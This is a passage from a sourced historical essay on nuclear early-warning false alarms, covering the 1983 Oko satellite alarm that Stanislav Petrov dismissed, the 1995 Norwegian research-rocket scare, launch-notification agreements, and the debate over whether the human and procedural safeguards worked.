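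*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) is the source of most public information about the satellites' design. Each satellite completed a long elliptical orbit twice a day, ranging from about 600 km to about 39,700 km above the Earth. It moved slowly near the top of its orbit, so it could watch the same region for hours. From high above northern Europe, it saw the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth's disc. It viewed them almost along the ground, so a rising missile soon stood out against black space.

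Each satellite could view missiles against the background of space for about six hours a day, so round-the-clock coverage required at least four satellites. The full design had nine, so that several could usually watch the same missile fields and sunlight was unlikely to blind them all at once. According to Podvig's list of launches and failures, seven were working in late September 1983.

American warning satellites looked down on the Earth and had to pick out rocket exhaust from sunlit clouds and land. The usual explanation for why the Soviets did not do the same is that their sensors and computers were not good enough. Podvig accepts this as one reason and adds others. A satellite kept permanently over America would have been out of radio contact with Soviet ground stations. Soviet planners also cared mainly about ICBMs fired from US territory, because they did not think submarine-launched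 ballistic missiles (SLBMs) alone could disarm the Soviet Union. As a result, Oko could not detect SLBMs.

A filter gave further protection against sunlight. *False alarm, nuclear danger*, by Forden, Podvig and the physicist Theodore Postol, gives the sensors' likely infrared wavelength as 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust shine strongly in these bands, while the same gases in cold air absorb the light. Sunlight reflected from low clouds at the Earth's edge passes through so much air on its way to the satellite that most of it is absorbed. The missile's light is also absorbed until the missile climbs to 10–15 km at the shorter wavelength, or 30–40 km at the longer. The designers thus gave up detecting missiles during roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

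The satellites sent their images to a control centre called Serpukhov-15, about 70 km southwest of Moscow. A computer there compared each bright spot with the known flare of a rocket and discarded those that did not match. Smaller telescopes on the satellites gave operators a separate view as a backup.

The satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite also carried an explosive charge to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites self-destructed this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military still put Oko on combat duty in 1982. According to Hoffman, superiors told the staff to work around the shortcomings and said they would be fixed later.

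### How sunlight could look like a launch

Forden, Podvig and Postol reconstructed the cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit. When the alarm sounded, the sun was directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a main ICBM field, as seen from the satellite.

On most days this would not have mattered, because clouds scatter sunlight in every direction and the air absorbs much of it, so little reaches any one satellite. Both protections probably failed this time. The clouds over Malmstrom seem to have been high, with little air above them to absorb the light. Near the autumn equinox, the sun could also line up with the missile field and the satellite so that the clouds reflected light like mirrors, sending many times the usual amount to the sensor. The satellite then detected intense light at the wavelengths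 of rocket exhaust over a missile field. As other clouds began to reflect in the same way, the computer counted more launches.

The three physicists call this "the guess now", and it depends on clouds whose presence they inferred. But the optical effect is real. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, discussed satellite images of rocket launches in which clouds near the Earth's edge were far brighter than clouds photographed at local noon, because the sun, the Earth and the satellite were almost in line.

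The reflection does not fully explain the alarm, since the computer should have rejected it. Podvig reports that the incident was later attributed to software that could not handle sun reflections properly. American satellite data of the time was filtered by comparing images taken ten seconds apart, which removed most natural flashes because a missile moves in that interval and a cloud hardly does. Soviet computers on the ground could in principle have applied a similar test, but either they did not or the reflections passed it.

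### The tension after Flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. They lost track of it when the two aircraft crossed paths, and mistakenly followed the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the target, but the ground controllers did not reconsider and ordered the pilot to fire.

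Three weeks before the satellite alarm, the Soviet air defence service, which included the satellite control centre, had acted on a false identification despite evidence against it.

US-Soviet relations were already bad. In March President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to build defences against its missiles. New American missiles were due in Western Europe that autumn. In 1981, as head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov had begun a worldwide search for signs that Washington was preparing a nuclear first strike, and he was now the Soviet leader. Chatham House argues that this long expectation of an attack would have made any warning more believable.

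That is probably true of the leadership, but less so of the officer on duty. Hoffman writes that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov thought nuclear war too destructive for either side to start, and privately took little notice of what party leaders said about the American enemy. The NATO exercise Able Archer, often mentioned in accounts of the alarm, did not take place until November.

### The night at Serpukhov-15

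Almost everything known about the night comes from Petrov, who kept silent for ten years and then gave many interviews. He was 44, an engineer, and deputy head of the department that wrote the system's "combat algorithms". He normally worked on software faults and took a shift as commander twice a month. In a 2016 interview quoted in WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he called the posting "beyond my wildest dreams".

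Hoffman gives the fullest account. The shift began at 7 p.m. The satellite on watch was the most sensitive in the fleet, and it was sending the computer more than thirty objects to examine instead of the usual fifteen or twenty. At 12:15 a.m. a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. On the wall map, a light came on at an American base, and the system rated the warning highly reliable.

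The operators jumped up and looked at Petrov through the window of the command post. He told them to sit down and start checking the system. A full check took ten minutes, which was too long to wait. The telescope images on his monitor showed no missile, and specialists viewing the images in a darkened room saw none either. The images were so faint that the specialists had to sit in the dark for two hours before viewing them.

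Petrov telephoned the duty officer at the headquarters of the early-warning system and said it was a false alarm. The officer replied "Got it" and did not ask for his reasons. They were still on the line when the panel showed a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth. The sign changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and the computer automatically sent a signal to higher levels of the military. Petrov repeated that the alarm was false.

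In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, based on an interview thirty years later, Petrov recalled freezing in his chair for a few seconds. He said the second reported launch came one minute after the first, while Hoffman puts it two minutes after. Petrov then waited, and relaxed when nothing had happened after 23 minutes.

### What Petrov's reasons were worth

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm is the small number of missiles. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) recounts that he told Hoffman, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The United States had a thousand Minuteman ICBMs, and he had been trained to expect a massive strike. Five missiles would have left most Soviet weapons intact and available for retaliation.

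This was his strongest argument because it did not depend on a fault in the equipment. Oko's coverage strengthened it, since the satellites watched all the American ICBM fields at once and a massive launch should have produced many more signals from several bases.

But the argument was only evidence against a planned ICBM attack. An accidental or unauthorised launch could have looked much like this, particularly when the screen showed only one missile. Petrov considered that very unlikely because he knew how many locks and people stood in the way of a launch. He also could not rule out a submarine attack, which Oko could not detect and which Soviet leaders had reason to fear as a way to kill them before they could respond. But adding five ICBMs to such an attack would have made little sense, because they would have taken longer to arrive and given the Soviet Union extra warning.

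Petrov's distrust of the system was reasonable but less specific. He knew that the military had rushed it into service and that it had faults. But in most of the recorded failures, satellites stopped working, which would make Oko miss real missiles rather than report false ones. According to Hoffman, the launch panel had never lit up like this before.

Petrov was also suspicious because the warning was so definite. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could have passed them all under those conditions. This may have been a good technical reason for someone who worked on the software, but the argument is awkward because a low reliability rating would presumably have made him doubt the warning too.

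The telescopes provided the only other sensor evidence available in the first minutes. A burning rocket should have appeared in them, and nobody saw one. But their images were faint, and the rules treated the people watching them as a support service whose reports could not override the computer. Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check altogether, in which case the lack of a sighting meant very little.

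Many accounts, including Washington Monthly's, add that Soviet radar showed nothing. This was not evidence of a false alarm when Petrov made his two calls, because he made both within the first few minutes, before radar could have detected any missiles. An ICBM took 30 to 35 minutes to arrive and radar gave 7 to 15 minutes' warning, so radar would have detected real missiles about 15 to 28 minutes after launch. Hoffman notes that it was probably too early for radar, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) also says that radar would have picked up missiles only minutes later. By the time Petrov relaxed, the lack of a radar report had begun to count as evidence that the alarm was false.

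Stanislav Petrov never claimed to have been sure that the alarm was false. In The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, he put the odds at "only 50/50". If he remembered this correctly, he told headquarters that the alarm was false when he thought there was an even chance it was real.

There is a case for the firmer report. If the attack had been real, calling it false could have deprived the leadership of most of the extra ten or twelve minutes that the satellites provided. The radars would still have raised an alarm later, with little time left. Petrov told the BBC that nobody could have corrected a mistake of his. That seems too strong, because the radar alarm could have led to a correction, though perhaps too late to be of much use.

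### Whether he withheld the alarm

Petrov told his superiors about the warning but did not confirm it. In the popular version of the story, he saved the world by keeping the warning to himself. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors. The BBC article opens with the same claim but later describes him calling headquarters to report a malfunction. In Hoffman's account, he called after a single reported launch, before the system had automatically sent anything up the chain of command.

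Petrov could not have hidden the later launch alerts. Podvig, interviewed in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), says that alerts moved automatically up the chain, through the air defence forces and the General Staff to the national leadership. Petrov was several layers below anyone who could order a launch. Podvig also thinks that no one would have launched missiles on such information, though he credits Petrov with courage for contradicting a computer the Soviet military was very proud of.

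How far the alarm travelled that night is less clear. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) states that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff. *False alarm, nuclear danger* says only that this is possible, because Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for information. GlobalSecurity's list *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* says that Oko's data reached the early-warning system's command post, which did not issue a false warning to the commands it was meant to notify.

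The list cites no source for this, but it agrees with an odd statement in Podvig's 2002 history that the system "almost generated a serious false alarm" in 1983. Most likely, the automatic signal reached at least the next headquarters, where officers already had Petrov's first report, and the warning system as a whole never declared an attack. How the system was designed to route a signal doesn't establish what people did with it that night, and there is little public evidence of what they did.

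Accounts differ on the date. A semi-official Russian history of the country's space and missile defences places the episode in July 1983. September is much more likely, because Petrov always gave that month and the reconstruction of the reflection depends on the sun's position near the equinox. Hoffman writes that the shift began on the evening of 26 September, which would put the alarm on the 27th. Most accounts place the alarm shortly after midnight on the 26th, which would mean the shift began on the 25th.

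The sources may also disagree about the satellite. Petrov knew it as No. 5, but Podvig's tables put Cosmos 1382 in the seventh of Oko's nine orbital slots and Cosmos 1341 in the fifth. The control centre may have used another numbering. According to Chatham House, Petrov checked other satellites and found that their readings matched. Such a match is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on one satellite's exact position, and Hoffman's detailed account does not mention the check.

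### The inquiry and the repairs

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, praised Petrov at first. Investigators then questioned him closely about why he had not written down events as they happened. He had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. A few days later he received an official reprimand, which he told the BBC was for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision.

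Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a fault in equipment that the military had put into service too early. In a 2004 interview quoted by Chatham House, he said that decorating him would have meant blaming somebody else, above all the eminent scientists who had built the system at enormous cost. This is his interpretation, but his reprimand for poor notes is consistent with it. The designers did face some criticism. The Russian history that dates the alarm to July mentions a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer.

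PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a Russian article that questions the Petrov legend, includes in the familiar story the claim that his decision ended his career. The evidence for this is weak. Petrov left the army the following year but later insisted that nobody had forced him out. The incident stayed secret until Votintsev disclosed it in the early 1990s.

Engineers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to Russia Matters. In March 1984 the Soviet Union also launched an Oko satellite into geostationary orbit, above a fixed point on the equator over the Atlantic. It viewed the American missile fields from a different direction, so a reflection was unlikely to dazzle both it and a satellite in elliptical orbit at the same moment.

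*False alarm, nuclear danger* treats this launch as consistent with the sunlight explanation, and the alarm may well have made the launch more urgent. But Podvig records that the Soviet Union had already registered the position in 1981 for its next generation of warning satellites, expecting to start using it in 1982. The new satellite was also useful because it could watch the missile fields all day and fill the gaps when others failed. It was still a first-generation Oko, with the same grazing view, and sunlight could blind it too.

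## The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a rocket climbing from the coast of northern Norway. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, computers or sunlit clouds had produced reports of missiles that did not exist, but this rocket was real and on a scientific flight. Russian officers did not recognise the rocket, apparently because a letter announcing the launch had never reached them.

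### The flight

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, it carried instruments into a fountain of electrically charged gas that streams thousands of miles into space from the day side of the Earth. The scientists wanted the rocket to fly through the fountain under an active aurora, so they could not fix a date in advance. Deehr's *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations* lists the conditions they were waiting for, including green arcs on a red background and pulsations in the magnetic field. They launched from the island of Andøya at 06:24:48 GMT, or 9:24 a.m. in Moscow.

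The motors burned for about a minute and a half. The rocket then coasted to a height of about 1,450 km, passed over the Svalbard islands and fell towards the Pole. Newspapers reported that it landed in the sea off Spitsbergen, the largest of the islands, while NASA says it hit the polar ice cap. NASA's account fits better with Norway's forecast, which put the impact of the last stage more than 500 km north of Svalbard. The flight lasted about 23 minutes.

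### How it could pass for a Trident

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the rocket flew into view of a radar near Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola peninsula. American submarines carry Trident missiles, and during the Cold War Soviet planners had thought an attack might well come from the seas off Norway. The Black Brant rose from the edge of those seas and dropped its stages one after another, as a Trident does. Norway had launched some 600 research rockets since 1962, but none this big, so the radar crews had not seen anything like it come from Andøya.

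*Nuclear Close Calls* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes the rocket as roughly the size of a Trident II missile, but *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995) gives its weight as about six tons, compared with nearly sixty for a Trident II. However, a radar crew would have judged the rocket mainly by its speed and path in the first minutes.

General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said shortly afterwards that a duty officer had reported a ballistic missile launched from Norwegian territory. He said it could have flown 3,500 km on its best trajectory, and gave that as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya, so a missile with that range could easily have reached it.

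His mention of Norwegian territory counts against the submarine theory but doesn't rule it out. Andøya lies on the outer coast, about 700 km from the radar, so the curve of the Earth would have hidden the rocket until it was at least 30 km up. The crew had to calculate the launch point backwards from the track, and a small error would have put that point at sea.

Russian planners had one scenario in which a war began with a single missile, though this was an even stranger opening than the five missiles Petrov had doubted in 1983. The missile would carry a nuclear warhead and explode high above the atmosphere, producing an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that could blind radars and disrupt communications before the main attack. A missile from the Norwegian coast could also have hit the nuclear-armed submarines based on the Kola peninsula within five or six minutes.

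### The alert

The fullest account of what happened next is Hoffman's March 1998 article in the Washington Post, which Roberts (1998) had printed in the Congressional Record as part of *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate. Much of Hoffman's account comes from Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Cheget, the briefcase terminal through which Russian leaders receive warnings and can authorize nuclear use.

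Devyanin described radar crews under pressure both to avoid false alarms and to report possible threats. Their superiors could reprimand them for a panicky false signal, but they also remembered Mathias Rust, a West German teenager who had flown a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed beside the Kremlin. They decided to report an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty also preferred to pass the alert on rather than risk being blamed for a disaster.

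The alert then went to the three Chegets through Kavkaz, a network of cables, radio links and satellites. President Boris Yeltsin had one, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev another, and Mikhail Kolesnikov, the Chief of the General Staff, the third. In this account, Yeltsin telephoned the other two and they followed the rocket on their terminals.

If Devyanin had the wording right, the crews' report was accurate, since they had not claimed to see an attack. Other accounts say the rocket was misidentified, but disagree on whether computers or people made the mistake. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), wrote that computers classified it as a combat missile. According to Chatham House, the warning system worked as intended, but its operators misjudged what it had detected.

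The rocket's track soon removed most of the doubt. Once the motors had stopped, a few minutes of tracking would have been enough to calculate that it would land far to the north. Officers at the radar station told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and that they had quickly sorted the matter out. Two Oko satellites were also watching the American ICBM fields, where nothing had been launched. The satellites could rule out a large attack from American soil, but not one from submarines.

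No official log is public, so nobody outside the Russian military can say exactly how many minutes this took. It is also unclear how far down the chain of command the alert went. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on Russian nuclear command, told Hoffman that a signal had gone out to the strategic forces to raise their readiness. Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly did not even reach the launch crews. The former CIA director James Woolsey, speaking before Congress in 1996, described "not a full strategic alert" but a greater degree of "strategic inquisitiveness".

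### What Yeltsin saw, and when

The public alarm began more than seven hours after the launch, at 13:46 GMT, when the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russian forces had shot down an incoming missile. The dollar rose, and callers began asking the head of the Andøya range whether he had attacked Moscow. Interfax withdrew the story just over an hour after reporting it, according to The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*. Vyacheslav Terekhov, the agency's deputy director, blamed a high-ranking military source. Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defences in the region, so the supposed interception should have raised suspicion at once.

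Later accounts sometimes confuse the two alarms. McKevitt writes in *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* that technicians spotted the rocket in the afternoon and that the world was in danger for just over an hour. The Interfax story stood uncorrected for that length of time.

Yeltsin spoke the next day, at the start of a trip to Lipetsk. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* reports that he told Terekhov he had used his black suitcase for the first time. He said he had linked up instantly with the defence minister and the generals, and that "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end".

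There are several reasons to doubt this. Yeltsin called the rocket small and suggested that somebody, hearing the media constantly describe the army as weak, had hoped to slip it past Russia's defences. But it was the largest rocket Andøya had launched, and it was full of transmitters. Kolesnikov made almost the same boast about tracking it. The army was doing badly in Chechnya, and both men had an obvious reason to advertise its competence. The newspaper Kommersant wrote the next morning that the rocket had been useful for a propaganda counter-offensive. According to Higgins, some Western military observers in Moscow thought Yeltsin might have invented the whole story of the suitcase.

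Podvig thinks Yeltsin probably did not use the Cheget on the day of the launch. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day, which would explain why he was so ready to talk about it. That evidence, however, is a private message Blair sent Podvig in 2014. The timing is also tight, because Yeltsin was already describing the event to Interfax on the day of the supposed demonstration.

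Podvig used to think differently. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, a PONARS Eurasia memo written ten years after the launch, he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket. His later view draws on an oral history workshop that the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas held in London for the twentieth anniversary. *The closest we came to nuclear war* (Pelopidas, 2016) describes the workshop as the first meeting of Norwegian, American and Russian participants in the event.

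Word of the launch probably reached a command centre in Moscow that morning, and Podvig accepts this too. The claim that Yeltsin watched the flight on his Cheget rests mainly on his own statement and Devyanin's account. Devyanin knew the equipment very well, but Hoffman does not place him at a command post that day, and some of what he described may be how the system was supposed to respond rather than what happened. The claim could be true, but writers often repeat it with far more confidence than the evidence allows.

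### How dangerous it was

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He argued in the 1999 book *War Scare* that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened the briefcase while believing the threat was real and being able to order a launch at once. Others went further. The arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's officers are believed to have told him that he had to launch. EUCOM, the US military's European command, states on a history page that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack".

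Podvig rated the alarm "3 out of 10" when asked by Russia Matters. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a leading Russian military research institute, told Hoffman that he saw no danger in it at all because nobody would decide to launch over one missile. By his own account, Yeltsin only made telephone calls and watched the rocket. No account describes him giving the preliminary command that would have readied the launch system.

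Both sides had motives for shaping the story. Izvestia's sources said that the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over the warning system in those years, and that the alarm gave the system's commanders a chance to show Yeltsin how useful they were. Russian accounts were not always reassuring. In 2014 the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda wrote that the launch had put the world at risk of a nuclear exchange, and added with some pride that it had restored trust in the armed forces. In Washington, Roberts used the alarm to argue for caution over enlarging NATO.

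Pry's ranking assumes that Yeltsin opened the Cheget that day and believed the threat was real. The first claim is in doubt, and there is hardly any evidence for the second. Earlier alarms also look more serious than the 1995 one, which involved a single rocket flying away from Russia. In January 1978, according to Podvig, the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and switched the combat computer to training mode without telling headquarters. The radar station then reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command post, including that of the General Staff. The warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

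Postol and Blair made a more modest argument, and it holds up better. They worried less about what nearly happened in January 1995 than about how the same system would behave in a crisis. Relations were unusually good at the time, and the year before, Russia and the United States had agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. If a harmless rocket could cause confusion in Moscow then, it might cause much more when leaders already expected an attack. The Russian military, by contrast, insisted that the system had stopped the alarm at the right point. The two readings are compatible, because a system that worked when relations were good could still fail in a crisis.

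### The notice that went astray

Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994 its Foreign Ministry sent a note to the embassies in Oslo about three rockets that scientists would fire between 15 January and 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon. The note listed the launch site and the areas where each stage would fall. Norway also put out a NOTAM, a notice to pilots and air traffic controllers, and broadcast the details on shipping radio on the day of the launch. Higgins reports that a Russian scientist was among the visitors at the range that morning.

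Many accounts say the Russian Foreign Ministry lost the note, which the ministry denied. The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice* reports that Yury Fokin, the official in charge of the relevant department, said the announcement had gone to the Defence Ministry on 28 December and again on the 30th. Fokin had good reason to shift the blame, but the Defence Ministry could easily have checked such exact dates. The military may well have lost the note after receiving it.

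The note's wording cannot have helped. It asked for the attention of "seagoing traffic", so a Russian official could have thought it concerned only ships. It described the Black Brant only as having four stages, without mentioning how high it would fly or that it was bigger than its predecessors, so an officer who did see the note might have filed it with hundreds of earlier ones. It ended by saying that no reply was necessary, so the Norwegians had no way of knowing whether it had reached anyone who needed it.

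More sensors would not have prevented this kind of false alarm. Kolesnikov boasted that three tracking stations had followed the rocket, but the crews needed to know what it was. That information existed only on paper in an office.

### Launch notification since then

The obvious remedy is for countries to announce their launches in a way that reliably reaches early-warning operators. A May 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union already required each to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or SLBM, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, which the two governments had agreed to set up in 1987. The agreement did not apply to a research rocket fired from Norway. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident, according to Podvig, but Chatham House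 notes that Norway still has no such centre or dedicated system with Russia.

A more ambitious plan was to share the warning data itself. In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange information on missile launches as their sensors detected them. The two countries ran a temporary centre in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case the date change disrupted their computers. That June, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together. The Moscow centre never opened, while officials argued for years over taxes and legal liability. By the time other leaders tried to revive the plan, relations had worsened.

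Such a centre would probably have helped in 1995. An American satellite could have shown that the rocket came from Andøya rather than from the sea, and an American officer could have told a Russian colleague within minutes. But the Russians would have been relying on the country they suspected. An advance notice has the advantage that the recipient can check it. Norway's note gave a predicted point of impact near 86 degrees north, and the Olenegorsk crew could have compared this with their own track. A match would have made an innocent flight by far the more likely explanation, though it would not have ruled out a nuclear explosion at the top of the arc.

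The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extended notification to many more countries. Its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. More than 140 states have joined, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, India and Norway, but China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not. The code is not legally binding. Its text does not clearly cover research rockets that never reach orbit, so it might not have applied to the Black Brant.

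Pairs of countries have filled some of these gaps. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, and Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020. The United States and China have no standing agreement, but China notified Washington before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024.

The 1988 agreement has outlasted most other arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in February 2023, but said at the time that it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement, which has no expiry date. In November 2024 it warned the United States about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, although the agreement covers only longer-range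 and submarine-launched missiles.

*Military Muscle-Flexing as Interstate Communication* (Åtland, Nilsen and Pedersen, 2022) examines the NOTAMs that Russia issued for live-fire exercises off Norway between 2015 and 2021. As the title suggests, such a notice can be a show of strength as well as a safety measure, though neighbours still learn from it where the missiles will fall. Launches from Norway are also increasing. In September 2026 a rocket from Andøya reached orbit for the first time, and the radars on the Kola peninsula will have to distinguish more and larger launches from missiles.

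## The view that the safeguards worked

None of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 led anyone to fire a nuclear weapon. Many officials and some analysts credit the safeguards for this. They accept that sensors and computers will sometimes report attacks that are not happening, but argue that several safeguards would also have to fail before a false report could start a war.

### The officials' verdict

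Brown argued this to Carter in the secret memorandum that Odom passed on after the alarm of 9 November 1979. He called the alarm a "freak incident" that had severely stressed the procedures for judging a warning, but found "considerable reassurance" in the outcome. He credited the duplicate warning paths and a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes", and concluded that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". After the alarms of June 1980, he trusted the computers less but still relied on human safeguards to prevent any irreversible act.

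Hart and Goldwater, a Democrat and a Republican, wrote more firmly that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war. Only trained people could order a response, and those people had judged the data correctly, so "the total system worked properly" even though its electronics had malfunctioned.

If the "total" system includes the officers, a computer error that they correct counts as a success, and only an irrevocable act would count as a failure. That standard is reasonable for judging whether war was close, but it is too lenient for judging how well the system works, because every false alarm that stops short of war counts as a success, however long people took to end it.

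### Accidents and decisions

The economist Thomas Schelling provided a theory for this view in 1960, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger a decision, so governments need to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. On this view, even a frightening false alarm is a close call only if someone came near to deciding to launch.

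Bruno Tertrais, deputy director of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French strategic research institute, uses much the same test. Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, re-examined the nuclear close calls since 1945, and his 2024 book *Pax atomica ?* draws on that work. According to Nonfiction.fr's *The past and future of nuclear deterrence*, the book examines eighteen moments when a state might have used nuclear weapons, including crises, wars, exercises and computer errors. Tertrais doubts that any of them brought the world to the brink, because political and military leaders either never considered using the weapons or consciously decided against it. Guilhaudis (2024), in *Note de lecture. Bruno Tertrais, Pax Atomica ?*, praises his courage in challenging a widely held belief.

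On false alarms, Tertrais argues that the safety mechanisms have always worked and now work far better than they did sixty years ago. Theatrum Belli's summary, *Livre : Pax atomica ?*, reports that he considers nuclear use through error or a loss of political control improbable today. According to the same summary, leaders in some past crises drew back "almost at the last moment", which is in tension with the claim that catastrophe was never close.

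His test also applies differently to false alarms than to crises. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to decide what to do about Cuba in 1962, whereas officers dismissed the NORAD warnings before they reached a president. This is good evidence that the officers' screening worked, but it can't show how a president would have behaved if the screening had failed. Podvig stresses that, for the Soviet alarms, much also depends on Soviet doctrine and command arrangements.

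Specialists have not settled how close any of these events came to war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 historical incidents but declined to rate how close each came. They contrast Tertrais's view with that of Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, which argues that the world has been lucky.

### Defenders of the present posture

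William Perry, a former US defence secretary, cited the NORAD alarms as a reason to retire today's American ICBMs. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defence consultant Peter Huessy uses the 1980 Senate report to defend the missiles. He calls talk of a near miss "greatly exaggerated", since nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference. For the years after 1980, he relies on conversations with people he mostly does not name.

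Huessy also argues, as the senators did not, that American forces "can always wait". The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* develops this argument. A president who doubts a warning can let the attack arrive and still retaliate, because enough American weapons would survive. Firing ICBMs in response to a false alarm "would be much worse than waiting out an attack". The ability to wait is probably the best reason to think that even a convincing false alarm need not start a war, but nothing obliges a president to wait. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* points out that the option to launch under attack remains for the present Minuteman III missiles and the Sentinel missiles due to replace them.

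Other defenders emphasise physical and procedural controls. According to NTI, the George W. Bush administration's 2002 nuclear policy review cited rigorous safeguards when it concluded that US forces were not on "hair trigger alert". As a candidate, Bush had wanted to take as many weapons as possible off such alert. In a 2024 letter to the Arms Control Association, Matthew Costlow listed manual locks, safing pins, and several control systems that can each send an order blocking a launch. The Air Force also has staff study ways to launch a missile without permission, and requires software that makes it much easier to stop a launch than to start one.

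The physicist Frank von Hippel, whose article Costlow was answering, replied in *The Author Responds* (2024) that these measures address a different danger from the one he was worried about, which was a launch that a president orders because of a mistaken warning. He is right, and the same reply applies to a former Air Force chief of staff quoted in NTI's *A Perfect Record*, who put the chance of an ICBM launch without the president's authorization "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Locks are designed to allow a launch when the order is valid, and a false alarm is dangerous because it might lead a president to give a valid order.

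### The argument as premises

Put together, the case rests on four premises:

- Errors are expected, so designers and officers prepare for them.
- A false warning can cause a launch only if several independent safeguards fail together.
- The early responses protect forces, and people can undo them.
- Each failure has led to a repair.

If all four claims are true, a false alarm is very unlikely to start a war, and the risk falls over time. The documents support some of the claims much better than others.

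### Whether errors are expected

The evidence for this premise is strong for sensors. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in the same period. Officers therefore had constant practice at dismissing odd sensor data.

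The NORAD staff were less prepared for errors in their own computers, which caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications fault might send out false information two or three times a year. This was an estimate, because nobody had kept records of such faults before June 1980. The lack of records suggests that NORAD either did not expect these errors or did not mean to learn from them.

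### Whether the safeguards are independent

In November 1979 and June 1980, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had evidence from direct sensor feeds that did not depend on NORAD's computers. This is the best-documented part of the case, since Brown reported it in secret and NORAD's chronology of the June alarm is consistent with it. But SAC was not fully independent of NORAD, because it received BMEWS data only through NORAD, whose equipment was producing the error on 3 June.

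The alarms also tested only the earlier safeguards. Nobody knows how reliable the later ones are, because no false warning has reached a missile attack conference.

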